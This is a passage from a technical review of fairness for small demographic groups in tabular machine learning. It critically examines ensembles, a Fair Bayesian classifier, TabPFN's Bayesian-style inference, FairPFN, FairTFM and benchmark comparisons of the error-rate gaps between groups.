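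Schweighofer and colleagues trace the uneven gains to how much the networks disagree about each group. Their measure for one person is

log(average probability of the true label) − average of log(probability of the true label)

If two networks give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the log of their average probability exceeds the average of their log probabilities by log 0.6 − (log 0.9 + log 0.3)/2 = 0.14. If both give it 0.6, the difference is zero and averaging changes nothing. One experiment tested whether this disagreement between networks explains why an ensemble helps some groups more than others. Each input from one group contained two different pictures of the same kind of garment, and each input from the other group contained one picture twice. Networks could rely on different pictures only in the first group, which received nearly all the benefit of the ensemble.

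Ensembles could therefore help a small group more than others, since predictions for a small group tend to vary more between networks. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, a 2023 study by Ko and colleagues found that ensembles had only positive effects, but it mostly defined groups as the classes that a network recognised best and worst. Neither study establishes what happens to a group with very few rows. Schweighofer and colleagues chose their age limit to give two groups of roughly equal size. All ten networks in an ensemble also learn from the same rows, so averaging reduces the effect of their random starting points but keeps any chance patterns in a small group's data.

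Schweighofer and colleagues removed the inequality that the ensemble had added by giving each group its own decision threshold. In the age-prediction task, this returned the ensemble's gap between the sexes to the level of a single network, with no loss of accuracy. As with separate and hierarchical models, the law may forbid using group membership this way.

### The Fair Bayesian classifier

In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), O'Neill and Costello object to regularisation and propose a Fair Bayesian classifier, which has no weights to penalise. It sorts people into cells, where everyone in a cell has the same value for every recorded characteristic. Continuous features must first be converted into categories. The Adult dataset, reduced to ten characteristics, with age in three bands and education in two levels, gives 1,376 cells for 45,222 people.

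Many of these cells are small, and minorities are far more likely than other people to be in the small ones. In the Adult dataset, 37% of non-white people are in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. Cells of 100 or more contain 25% of non-white people and 75% of white people.

For each cell of N people, the classifier updates a flat Beta prior with the number of positives, as in the earlier estimates of error rates. The next step is a consistency test. Identical people must get identical predictions, so the classifier can predict either 0 positives in the cell or N. It calculates how many positives a new sample of N people from the same population would contain, allowing for uncertainty about the rate, and rejects a prediction that would be too extreme. The result is one of four verdicts:

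- only "no" is consistent with the data
- only "yes" is consistent
- both are consistent, so the cell is ambiguous
- neither is consistent, so the classifier abstains

In a cell of six people with three positives, a new sample of six would have no positives about 5% of the time. The classifier can't rule out either answer, so the cell is ambiguous. In a cell of 100 with 51 positives, a new sample of 100 would almost certainly contain both positives and negatives, so the classifier rejects both answers and abstains. Abstention therefore requires enough evidence to reject both answers, although the paper's discussion sometimes presents it as a response to too little evidence, and the previous section repeated that description.

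The test is also very lenient. In Adult it rejects an answer only if the chance of so extreme a result is below about 5 in 100 million, because at much stricter levels the requirements for different cells contradict one another. At this level, even a cell with no high earners needs 13 members before the test alone can determine that the answer is "no", and a cell needs at least 38 members before the classifier can abstain. The classifier therefore never abstains on the cells of 25 or fewer members that contain so many non-white people.

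For ambiguous cells, the classifier uses broader cells, which leave some characteristics unspecified. One broader cell in Adult contains married, non-white women aged 25 to 60 with more education and an office job, whatever their type of employer or country of origin. It has 103 members, 34 of them high earners, and the test allows between 2 and 67 positive predictions. For every broader cell, the positive predictions in the small cells it contains must add up to a number within its allowed range. An optimisation program searches for assignments that satisfy all of these requirements, which number more than 50,000 for Adult. Among these assignments, it ranks those that agree with the majority in each small cell higher, and gives more weight to larger cells and clearer majorities. A final step picks the assignment that best fits the broader cells.

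A decision tree and a neural network both predicted no high earners among the 103 women, which is outside the range. The Fair Bayesian classifier did better, predicting ten, but even if all ten are correct, its true positive rate for these women is only 29%. A classifier can therefore pass the test and still miss most of the positives in a group.

### Is the accuracy comparison fair?

The classifier abstained on 9.6% of people in COMPAS, 11.3% in the Bank data and 50.4% in Adult. O'Neill and Costello compared its accuracy on everyone else with that of a decision tree, a neural network, and a logistic regression corrected to make its probabilities match observed frequencies in many subgroups. The table shows the strongest of these three for each dataset, which was the tree for Adult and the neural network for COMPAS and Bank. The second column is the average size of the cells on which the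 Fair Bayesian classifier made a prediction, calculated from the published counts.

| Dataset | People per cell | Fair Bayesian | Strongest alternative | Lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 3.3 | 77.6% | 68.7% | 8.9 |
| Bank | 9.1 | 93.6% | 91.5% | 2.1 |
| Adult | 17.1 | 94.2% | 93.5% | 0.7 |

The method also outperforms the alternatives in every demographic group reported. For white women in the COMPAS dataset, its accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 71.0% for the best alternative.

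Leaving out the abstentions raises every model's score, because the omitted cells are those with the most evenly mixed outcomes. The 94.2% for Adult therefore can't be compared with the roughly 85% that ordinary classifiers reach on the whole dataset. All four models were scored on the same people, so the omission doesn't by itself explain the lead, but the Fair Bayesian classifier's abstentions determined who those people were. A fairer comparison would leave out each model's least certain cases, with the same number omitted for every model.

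The larger problem is that the Fair Bayesian classifier was tested on the same people whose outcomes it had used to make its predictions. The alternatives had also been trained on about 80% of these people, but O'Neill and Costello chose the alternatives' settings by cross-validation, which favours accuracy on new people over accuracy on people in the training data. The Fair Bayesian classifier had no such safeguard. In a cell with one member, it predicts that person's own outcome unless the requirements of the broader cells prevent this.

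If each outcome is a coin toss and every cell has three members, predicting the majority outcome in each cell will be right, on average, for 75% of those same people and 50% of new ones. COMPAS has about three people per cell, so memorisation could account for much or all of the lead there. Memorisation would also produce a smaller lead as cells grow, which is the pattern in the table. O'Neill and Costello attribute this pattern to their method's better handling of small samples, and results on the original data can't distinguish the two explanations.

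O'Neill and Costello argue that the classifier can't overfit in the usual sense because small cells get wide ranges. These ranges prevent the test from settling a small cell too early, but the optimisation program must still choose a label for the cell, and it starts from the majority outcome among the few people in it. O'Neill and Costello evaluated the classifier on the full data because splitting the data would break up the cells that define consistency. That is a good reason for measuring consistency this way, but measuring accuracy for small groups requires testing on people whose outcomes the classifier has not seen, which they leave to future work.

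## How TabPFN imitates Bayesian inference and what that implies for groups

The Fair Bayesian classifier gives every cell a flat prior, which contains no information about anyone. TabPFN applies a much richer prior to a new table. This prior is defined by a program that generates random tables, not by a written formula. A neural network learns to imitate Bayesian inference by training on these tables. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and called the trained network a prior-data fitted network.

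### Training on random tables

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from the company that develops TabPFN, describes how the generator makes a table:

1. It chooses the number of rows and columns and draws a random causal graph, which is a set of variables connected by arrows that never form a loop.
2. It gives each variable some random noise, then follows the arrows and calculates each variable from those that point to it, using randomly chosen functions. Each pass through the graph produces one row.
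3. It picks some of the variables as features and another as the label.

Training then hides the labels of some rows. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, receives the other rows with their labels (the context) and the features of a row whose label is hidden. It outputs a probability for each possible label, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

loss = average of −log q(y | x, D)

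where D is the context, x the features of the row with the hidden label, y that label, and q(y | x, D) the probability that the network gave it. The average covers all the tables the generator could produce.

Müller and colleagues prove that the posterior predictive distribution minimises this loss. Suppose that, among all synthetic tables with context D and a further row with features x, that row's label is "yes" in 70%. A network that gives "yes" a probability of q has an average loss in these cases of

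−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

This is 0.69 for q = 0.5, 0.61 for q = 0.7 and 0.76 for q = 0.9, and the minimum is at exactly 0.7. In general, if p is the true distribution of the label given x and D,

average loss at x and D = entropy of p + divergence of q from p

The network can't change the entropy, and the divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero only when q equals p. By Bayes' rule, p is

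p(y | x, D) = sum over all mechanisms t of p(y | x, t) × p(t | x, D)

where a mechanism is one causal graph with its functions. This is the posterior predictive distribution. A mechanism has more weight if the generator draws it often and if it makes the observed data likely.

If the generator made only tables with useless features and a single rate of positives, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best possible network would reproduce the earlier rule of succession. Given N rows with K positives, it would output (K + 1)/(N + 2), although nobody had programmed that rule.

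A real network only approximates the minimum. Müller and colleagues tested one on Gaussian processes, where the exact answer is known, and its means and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones. *Universal priors* (2026) compared a transformer with a hierarchical Bayes estimator, using priors simple enough to calculate the estimator exactly, and the transformer came very close. Both tests used data from the distribution the network was trained on, and a real table may not resemble that data.

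### Prediction on a real table

A developer gives TabPFN the labelled rows as context, along with the new rows to classify. The network's weights stay fixed, and a single pass gives the predictions. By default, Prior Labs' software averages the predictions from eight such passes over rearranged or transformed versions of the table.

In version 3, the last step is a weighted vote of the context rows:

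P("yes") = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the weights w, which add up to 1, are larger for rows that the network represents as similar to the new one. The model averages several such votes. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that version 2 behaves in much the same way. A vote based on the attention weights in one late layer had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's probabilities across 49 datasets. Making those weights equal reduced accuracy from 87% to 49%, no better than always predicting the most common label. The rival model TabICLv2 behaves differently, as if it compared each new row with the average of each class, so findings about groups in TabPFN may not apply to other tabular foundation models.

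Noah Hollmann and colleagues published the first TabPFN in 2023 and the second in *Nature* in 2025. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives the size limits of all versions:

| Version | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2023) | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 (2025) | 10,000 | 500 |
| 2.5 and 2.6 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

Version 3 can't handle its maximum number of rows and its maximum number of features together. Prior Labs validated it for a million rows with 200 features or 100,000 rows with 2,000 features. Versions 3 and 3.5 were still the latest in November 2026, according to *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026).

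The first version of TabPFN was trained on contexts of at most 1,023 rows, yet its predictions kept improving on larger tables. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, explains this by separating bias from variance. In simulated data with five features, the variance fell in proportion to 1/n, while the bias fell until about 1,000 rows and then levelled off. Variance falls because each row has less influence in a larger context. The bias would disappear only if rows unlike the one being predicted lost all their influence, but attention in a standard transformer always gives them some weight. When Nagler restricted the context to the nearest neighbours of the row being predicted, the bias kept falling beyond 1,000 rows, though the variance was slightly higher.

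### The regularisation hypothesis

Liu and colleagues suggest that TabPFN's Bayesian-style inference might reduce overfitting to biased or undersampled data, and so make predictions fairer when data are scarce. Their experiments found only moderate and inconsistent improvements in fairness, but we can still work out when the hypothesis should hold from how TabPFN is trained.

It is plausible as far as overfitting goes. In the earlier example of five high earners who all worked for the government, exact Bayesian inference would also take into account the many mechanisms in which government work makes no difference. Five cases can't rule those out, so the coincidence would have limited influence on the prediction.

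Guarding against coincidental patterns can also suppress real differences between groups. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN as averaging over simple causal explanations of the data. One pattern for everybody is usually simpler than a separate pattern for a rare category, so the separate pattern needs more evidence.

The synthetic tables contain no demographic facts, so the prior can't carry over stereotypes from historical records. It also can't supply information missing from a small group's own rows. TabPFN treats the sensitive attribute like any other column. If the developer leaves that column out and no other column reveals the group, members of the group get the same predictions as anyone else with the same features.

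The loss doesn't reward equal error rates across groups. If training reached the exact minimum, averaging the loss over all rows wouldn't disadvantage rare groups, because the best prediction for each x and D doesn't depend on how common that pair is. But a network of limited size has to make some errors, and, as in ordinary training, errors on rare rows add little to the average loss.

Version 3.5 also trains on synthetic tables in which the test rows come from a different group than the context rows. Prior Labs report that on benchmark tasks of this kind, where the new group might be a hospital or country, the model matches the best alternatives for datasets of up to 100,000 rows. This training may help with groups that are missing from the context, but the benchmark results don't show how the model treats a demographic group that has a few rows there.

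### Twenty rows among 500

A simplified prior shows what exact inference would do with a small group. Suppose the context has 480 people from a large group, 30% of them positive, and 20 from a small group, and only the group column could be informative. In 80% of the generator's tables, this column has no effect. In the other 20%, the small group has its own rate, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the large group's rate is treated as known, Bayes' rule gives these predictions for a new member of the small group:

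| Positives among the 20 | Probability that the group differs | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 28% | 0.36 |
| 12 | 76% | 0.52 |
| 14 | 98% | 0.67 |

With 10 positives out of 20, the prediction rises only from 0.30 to 0.36, but with 14 it rises almost to the group's raw rate of 0.70. A Beta prior with a fixed weight would move every raw rate the same fraction of the way towards 0.30. Here the pull is strong when the raw rate is moderately different from 0.30 and almost disappears when the difference is large.

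The next table averages over all the samples of 20 that a group could produce. "Typical error" is again the root mean squared error.

| True rate in the small group | Average prediction | Typical error | Typical error of the raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

If the small group follows the majority's pattern, Liu and colleagues' hypothesis is right, and the prior removes about 70% of the error. If the group's true rate is 0.50, the prior increases the error, and the prediction is 0.36 or lower in 59% of samples. If the true rate is 0.70, the evidence is usually strong enough to outweigh the prior, but in the samples where it isn't, the prediction is far too low.

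These figures depend on how often the generator makes tables in which a rare category matters. The 20% is an invented value, and ten positives would give a prediction of 0.42 if it were 50%, or 0.32 if it were 5%. The same applies to other columns. If education predicts income in the large group but not in the small one, 20 rows will seldom be enough to show the difference, and the prediction will mostly follow the large group's pattern.

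With ten times as many rows in the same mix, exact inference would no longer have this problem. If 100 of 200 people in the small group were positive, that would be enough evidence that the group differs, and the prediction would be about 0.50. TabPFN might still have the problem, for the reason Nagler gives. Suppose its attention weights make each row from a person's own group count 24 times as much as any other row. For someone in the small group, that group's 20 rows then have the same total weight as the other 480. If the positive rates are 0.50 and 0.30, the prediction is (0.50 + 0.30)/2 = 0.40. With 200 and 4,800 rows and the same relative weights, it is still 0.40. Version 3 adjusts its attention to the size of the context, so newer versions may be able to keep reducing this bias well beyond 1,000 rows.

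TabPFN's predictions for a small group needn't always move towards the majority's. In *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) point out that the new row's own features also affect which mechanisms seem likely, an effect that earlier theory ignored. In one of their examples, each label has a cluster of points, and the context contains many rows with label 0 and few with label 1. A new row far from both clusters is more likely to get label 1, because the location of that cluster is less certain. By the same logic, TabPFN could push its prediction for a person from a small group towards the rarer label just because that person's features are unusual.

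For typical rows, this effect fades as the context grows. A worse problem can remain if the generator can't produce anything like the real table. Inference then settles on the mechanism that best fits the features and labels together, and Kobialka and colleagues prove that this mechanism's label predictions can be arbitrarily worse than the best available under the prior. Most of the evidence about the feature distribution comes from the majority's rows, so a small group could be badly affected, though their paper doesn't test this.

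### FairPFN and the removal of a causal effect

If the prior comes from a generator, developers can change what the network learns by changing the synthetic tables. Robertson and colleagues did this to remove the causal effect of a sensitive attribute. Their generator makes two versions of each table. In the first, the attribute can influence the features and the label. The second removes that influence by cutting every arrow that leads out of the attribute in the causal graph. The network receives the first version as its context, including the biased labels, but the loss compares its predictions with labels from the second. It therefore learns to predict the outcome a person would have had if the attribute had no effect. Training used about 1.5 million random mechanisms and took three days on one graphics card.

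On 40% of 600 synthetic datasets, which ranged from 100 to 10,000 rows, no other method beat FairPFN on accuracy or fairness without doing worse on the other. The protected attribute's remaining average effect on predictions was usually small. Outliers of up to 0.2 in either direction came mainly from datasets with fewer than 250 rows, where a causal effect is hard to tell from a coincidence.

On the Law and Adult datasets, the remaining effect was below 0.01, with little loss of accuracy. These estimates depend on causal graphs that Robertson and colleagues had to assume, because nobody can observe the same applicant with a different race.

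FairPFN handles only one binary sensitive attribute, which no other variable in the table can influence. If there are several sensitive attributes, or if other variables influence the attribute, it behaves like an ordinary classifier. On the Law data, it reduced the influence of race but made its predictions more strongly correlated with sex. Removing a sensitive attribute's causal effect also doesn't guarantee equal error rates across groups.

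### FairTFM and the hidden attribute

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, aim at the gaps between groups directly. For each synthetic table, they pick a random feature to serve as the sensitive attribute, divide it into categories if necessary, and remove it from the ordinary features. Their network, FairTFM, sees this attribute for the context rows but not for the new ones. It has two outputs, one for the label and one for the attribute, and the loss is

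loss = log loss for the label + λ × log loss for the attribute

The part of the network that predicts the attribute trains normally. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the training signal as it passes from there into the shared part of the network, which therefore learns representations from which the attribute is hard to predict. A larger λ strengthens this effect.

Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM on 120 tasks from the American Community Survey, one for each combination of five prediction targets, three sensitive attributes and eight states. The table shows averages over these tasks.

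| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5 | 77.0% | 0.121 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.078 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.077 | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0.076 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.072 |

Compared with TabPFN 2.5, FairTFM reduces the gaps by 32% to 75% and loses four to eight percentage points of accuracy. Kenfack and colleagues report a relative accuracy loss of 2% to 11%, but the 2% comes from a comparison with boosted trees. The smallest relative loss against TabPFN 2.5 is 5%. FairPFN's accuracy is low partly because it predicts what outcomes would be without the attribute's effect, while the test compares its predictions with the recorded outcomes.

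Some of FairTFM's loss of accuracy comes from its small network and its training on 300,000 tables of only 150 rows each, rather than from the fairness training. A better baseline is the same network trained on the same kind of tables without the fairness components. On ten of the tasks, this baseline was about as accurate as FairTFM with λ = 0.7 but had larger gaps between groups, which is good evidence that the training signal works, at least at this scale. Conventional models trained with fairness constraints did better than FairTFM on some measures when age was the sensitive attribute, but they need retraining for each new task.

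The gaps are uncertain for the smallest groups. The test sets have roughly 700 to 2,400 people, and one of the eight states is Maine, where less than 2% of the population is Black. A race gap measured there depends on a few dozen Black respondents at most. Because the reported gaps are absolute values, noise inflates them for every model.

Hiding the attribute also makes predictions less accurate for a small group that really differs. In the example of 20 rows among 500, if ten of the 20 were positive, a network that couldn't use group membership would predict about 0.31 for everyone. The demographic parity gap would be zero, but if the group's true rate is 0.50, its members' predictions would be even further from the truth than with the simplified prior. FairTFM does not hide the attribute perfectly, but with λ = 25, a classifier trained on its representations predicted the attribute only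 slightly better than chance (AUC 0.54, compared with 0.78 from the original features).

The released versions are narrower than the method. According to FairTFM's *Model Card*, they are limited to binary labels and a single binary attribute, so they can't address intersecting groups directly. The card also says users must know the attribute at prediction time, whereas the paper says the network never receives it for new rows.

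## How dataset size changes the gaps in different model families

FairPFN and FairTFM are trained specifically to reduce gaps between groups. If the regularisation hypothesis is right, ordinary TabPFN should already have smaller gaps than conventional models when data are scarce. Liu and colleagues tested this, and several other studies have compared model families on the same few datasets.

### Five models from 500 rows upwards

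Liu and colleagues compared:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- a random forest of 50 trees, each at most five levels deep
- a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units and an L2 penalty
- TabPFN with a context of up to 5,000 training rows
- TabPFN fine-tuned on each dataset, with the same limit on the context

All five models are regularized in some way. By the usual convention, setting C = 0.1 in logistic regression gives each weight a normal prior with a standard deviation of about 0.3, which affects the fit far more with 500 rows than with 40,000. The experiment therefore compares models with different priors and penalties, and doesn't show what happens without any.

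Liu and colleagues trained on 500, 1,000 and 10,000 rows of Adult and Law, and on the full datasets. For Heart and Bank, they used all of the data. They report that with 500 rows of Adult, both versions of TabPFN had "significantly lower" demographic parity gaps than the other models, averaged over race and sex. They give no significance test or error margin for this claim. Beyond 10,000 rows, the equalised odds gaps of both TabPFN versions rose moderately on Adult and fluctuated slightly on Law.

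The results for large datasets reveal little about plain TabPFN, because its context never exceeds 5,000 rows. Using the full Adult data instead of 10,000 rows gives the fine-tuned version more training data, but only changes which 5,000 rows the plain version gets.

Samples of every size also keep the same mix of people. A sample of 500 from Adult contains about 160 women, 18 of them high earners, and about five American Indian respondents. Because all groups grow together, the experiment can't separate the effect of a group's own number of rows from the effect of the total number, the two terms in Rolf and colleagues' law.

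A lower demographic parity gap doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, either. A classifier that makes no errors has an equalised odds gap of zero, but its demographic parity gap equals the real difference in outcomes. On Heart, logistic regression was 84% accurate, with a demographic parity gap of 0.23 and an equalised odds gap of 0.20 for the first of the two sensitive attributes. Fine-tuned TabPFN was 99% accurate, with gaps of 0.35 and 0.03 respectively. With 500 rows of Adult, TabPFN could have a smaller demographic parity gap because shrinkage tends to make it predict fewer high incomes for everyone. The paper doesn't report the rates used to calculate the gaps, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

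### A second set of results for 500 rows

For a later test of selection bias, Liu and colleagues also trained all five models on unbiased samples of 500 rows. The table gives the results for Adult and Law, with gaps averaged over race and sex.

| Model | Accuracy, Adult | Demographic parity gap, Adult | Equalised odds gap, Adult | Demographic parity gap, Law | Equalised odds gap, Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
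| Logistic regression | 83% | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Random forest | 86% | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Neural network | 88% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| TabPFN | 86% | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned TabPFN | 86% | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

Here TabPFN has a larger demographic parity gap on Adult than the random forest and logistic regression, and on Law both of its gaps are the largest. This contradicts the claim about 500 rows, although the dataset, the models and the averaging are the same. The two experiments probably used different random samples. If that reversed the ranking, five runs per figure in the table are too few to establish which model has the smaller gap.

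The paper doesn't state how many people were in the test sets, but some results suggest very few. The neural network reached 88% accuracy on Adult after training on 500 rows, while ordinary classifiers reach about 85% with the full data. On Bank, TabPFN was 99% accurate but had an average equalised odds gap of 0.49, compared with about 0.12 when Liu and colleagues used all 5,000 rows. A classifier that is wrong about only 1% of people can have a gap that large only if one of the rates was calculated from at most about 2 or 3% of the test set.

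The Heart results are also puzzling because Liu and colleagues describe samples of 500 rows, but the dataset has only 303. They may have drawn rows with replacement or used a version with duplicates. The same patient's record could then appear in both the training and the test data, which would also help explain the 99% accuracy.

### Selection bias and a reversed correlation

To simulate selection bias, Liu and colleagues removed 70% of a chosen subgroup and again trained on 500 rows. In the Adult dataset, the subgroup was women who worked long hours. TabPFN's prior gave no clear protection against this bias. Its demographic parity gap rose from 0.16 to 0.23, while the random forest's rose from 0.12 to 0.16 and logistic regression's from 0.13 to 0.21.

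In Law, the gaps mostly shrank when minority students with high admission test scores were removed. TabPFN's equalised odds gap fell from 0.49 to 0.33 and the random forest's from 0.33 to 0.23. According to the paper's discussion, TabPFN had the smallest equalised odds gap on Law, but the paper's table shows that the random forest did. This is the paper's only experiment that removes members of a particular group. Because the people removed have unusual features, the experiment can't separate the effect of scarcity from the effect of skewed selection.

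Another test added an artificial feature that was higher for positives in the training data and lower for positives in the test data. On Heart, TabPFN kept 87% of its predictions when the correlation reversed, compared with 51% for logistic regression. On Adult, all five models kept between 81% and 85%. On Law, TabPFN kept 27% and the random forest 62%. TabPFN therefore resisted the misleading feature only on some datasets, and the gaps showed no consistent pattern. The feature was misleading for everyone in the data, so the test has little bearing on small groups.

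### Adjusted and unadjusted models

Schiffman (2025), in *Do Foundation Models Learn Fair Representations?*, compared TabPFN with logistic regression, a random forest and CatBoost, a form of boosted trees. He tested each model as trained and again after adjusting its decision thresholds. The adjustment gives each group its own threshold, chosen to bring the group's true positive rate as close as possible to the overall rate. These are the equal opportunity gaps, by sex for Adult and German Credit and by race for COMPAS:

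| Model | Adult, raw | Adult, adjusted | German Credit, raw | German Credit, adjusted | COMPAS, raw | COMPAS, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.084 | 0.013 | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.819 | 0.666 |
| Logistic regression | 0.102 | 0.029 | 0.077 | 0.043 | 0.866 | 0.599 |
| Random forest | 0.088 | 0.032 | 0.060 | 0.049 | 0.694 | 0.679 |
| TabPFN | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0.727 | 0.426 |

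The raw gaps on Adult range from 0.084 to 0.102, and Schiffman found no significant difference between models. He used five-fold cross-validation, and each fold of Adult contains about 350 high-earning women, so the standard error of the gap within one fold is about 0.03. With only five folds to compare, the test could easily miss small differences.

On Adult, TabPFN and logistic regression have similar gaps both before the thresholds are adjusted (0.099 and 0.102) and after (0.025 and 0.029). The paper's headline claim that TabPFN's gap is 3.4 times as large compares TabPFN's gap before adjustment with logistic regression's gap after it. The results support a narrower conclusion, that adjusting the thresholds matters much more on Adult than choosing between these models. The adjustment lowered TabPFN's accuracy by one percentage point.

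Schiffman also writes that the adjustment reduced gaps by 71–87% across all models, but the reductions range from 64% to 85% in his Adult table and from 2% to 41% on COMPAS. CatBoost's gap increased on German Credit, though, as noted earlier, that data can't show a sex gap.

Schiffman's COMPAS gaps are too large to trust as reported. A gap of 0.866 would mean, for example, that the model recognises 93% of the positives in one group and 6% in the other. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), four kinds of conventional model trained on COMPAS had average gaps between the two racial groups of 0.24 in true positive rate and about 0.28 in false positive rate. Schiffman's logistic regression also has a balanced accuracy of 0.299 for its worst group, which is far worse than guessing. His formulas are for two groups, but he may have compared all the racial categories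 in COMPAS, some of which have only a few people in each test fold.

### Choosing which rows TabPFN sees

A developer can also try to reduce a tabular foundation model's gaps by choosing different context rows. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this on eight datasets with TabPFN version 2, TabICL and TabDPT. Unlike the other two, TabDPT was trained on real tables instead of synthetic ones. With randomly chosen rows, none of the three models consistently had the smallest gaps.

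The table gives TabPFN's equalised odds gaps for two methods of selecting rows. One takes equal numbers from each group. The other takes rows whose group is hard to guess, which is meant to keep the model from easily learning to rely on group membership. The groups are men and women except in Diabetes (race) and German Credit (age), and the first five datasets are American Community Survey tasks for Alabama.

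| Dataset | Rows | Random context | Group-balanced | Uncertain group | Accuracy change with uncertain group, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 22,268 | 0.059 | 0.058 | 0.036 | −0.6 |
| Employment | 47,777 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.070 | −0.5 |
| Public health insurance | 18,525 | 0.052 | 0.058 | 0.078 | −3.1 |
| Commuting time | 19,492 | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.075 | −0.5 |
| Change of address | 8,625 | 0.065 | 0.084 | 0.043 | −0.3 |
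| Diabetes | 38,575 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.036 | −0.4 |
| German Credit | 990 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.119 | −0.8 |
| CelebA (tabular attributes) | 202,599 | 0.120 | 0.132 | 0.055 | −0.7 |

Balancing the groups barely changed the gap on most datasets, and the largest change, an increase of 0.037 on German Credit, is well within the variation between runs. Kenfack and colleagues infer that the gaps have causes other than unequal representation. That is true of these tasks, but none of them is a good test of scarcity. Men and women are both numerous in the survey data, and even the smaller racial group in Diabetes appears to have thousands of members.

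Selecting rows whose group is uncertain reduced the gap on six of the eight datasets, with the largest reduction on CelebA. It increased the gap on the other two, public health insurance and diabetes, so the paper's statement that it "consistently improves" fairness is too strong for these settings. On Adult, the method lowered the demographic parity gap from 0.170 to 0.055, but accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.1%.

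This method could fail completely for a very small group. It first trains a classifier to predict each row's group. For each row, the error is 1 minus the probability that this classifier gives to the correct group. Let τ be the 95th percentile of these errors. If p is the predicted probability that a row belongs to the small group, the method keeps the row only if

p ≤ τ and 1 − p ≤ τ

Both conditions can hold only if τ is at least 0.5, which requires the classifier to assign at least about 5% of rows to the wrong group. If the small group is 1% of the data, a classifier that assigns everyone to the majority is wrong for only 1% of rows. By the paper's formulas, τ would then normally fall below 0.5 and the method would keep no rows.

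Kenfack and colleagues also tried a standard preprocessing step that removes linear correlations between the features and the sensitive attribute. On the income task, it raised TabPFN's equal opportunity gap from 0.055 to 0.274. The step shifts each feature by an amount that depends on the person's group, and TabPFN could recover gender from the shifted features with 100% accuracy. Applying the step only to the context rows prevented this and reduced the gaps.

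The most relevant experiment varied TabPFN's context from 100 to 5,000 rows. Accuracy rose substantially with more rows, especially at the small sizes. The gaps between men and women rose slightly up to about 700 rows and then levelled off, so scarce data didn't produce larger gaps here. A prior that protects the smaller group could explain this pattern, but so could the general drop in positive predictions that shrinkage can cause. Separate true positive rates for men and women would help distinguish the two explanations.

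Conventional models don't always follow the same pattern. In the earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, the gap between men and women narrowed for random forests as the training data grew. But the datasets and measures differ, so this contrast doesn't establish a difference between TabPFN and random forests.

### Similar gaps at a fixed size

A broader comparison of model families comes from the 120 census tasks on which Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM in 2026. The datasets have between about 3,500 and 12,000 rows, four-fifths of them for training. The averages for the ordinary models are:

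| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 77.1% | 0.120 | 0.096 | 0.140 |
| TabPFN 2.5 | 77.0% | 0.121 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| Random forest | 74.5% | 0.113 | 0.100 | 0.147 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 74.4% | 0.116 | 0.097 | 0.144 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 0.107 | 0.094 | 0.134 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.6% | 0.106 | 0.093 | 0.139 |

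Accuracy varies by more than five points, but the equal opportunity gaps all lie between 0.093 and 0.100. Kenfack and colleagues describe the two foundation models as the most accurate and the least fair. These models have the largest gaps in demographic parity, where the differences are small, but the random forest has the largest gaps on the other two measures.

This is the strongest evidence here that choosing a foundation model instead of a conventional one makes little difference to the average gap. It applies to datasets of a few thousand rows and to groups defined by gender, race (Black or White), or age (above or below 25). The benchmark doesn't measure how the gaps change when the same task has fewer rows.

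### Conventional models trained on part of the data

In *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024) trained logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and AdaBoost (a form of boosted trees) on between 10% and 100% of the training data from five datasets, repeating the training 50 times at each size. They compared the difference between groups in the recorded outcomes with the difference in the models' predictions. When the training samples were small, those with a larger difference in outcomes tended to produce models with a larger difference in predictions. This correlation weakened as the samples grew.

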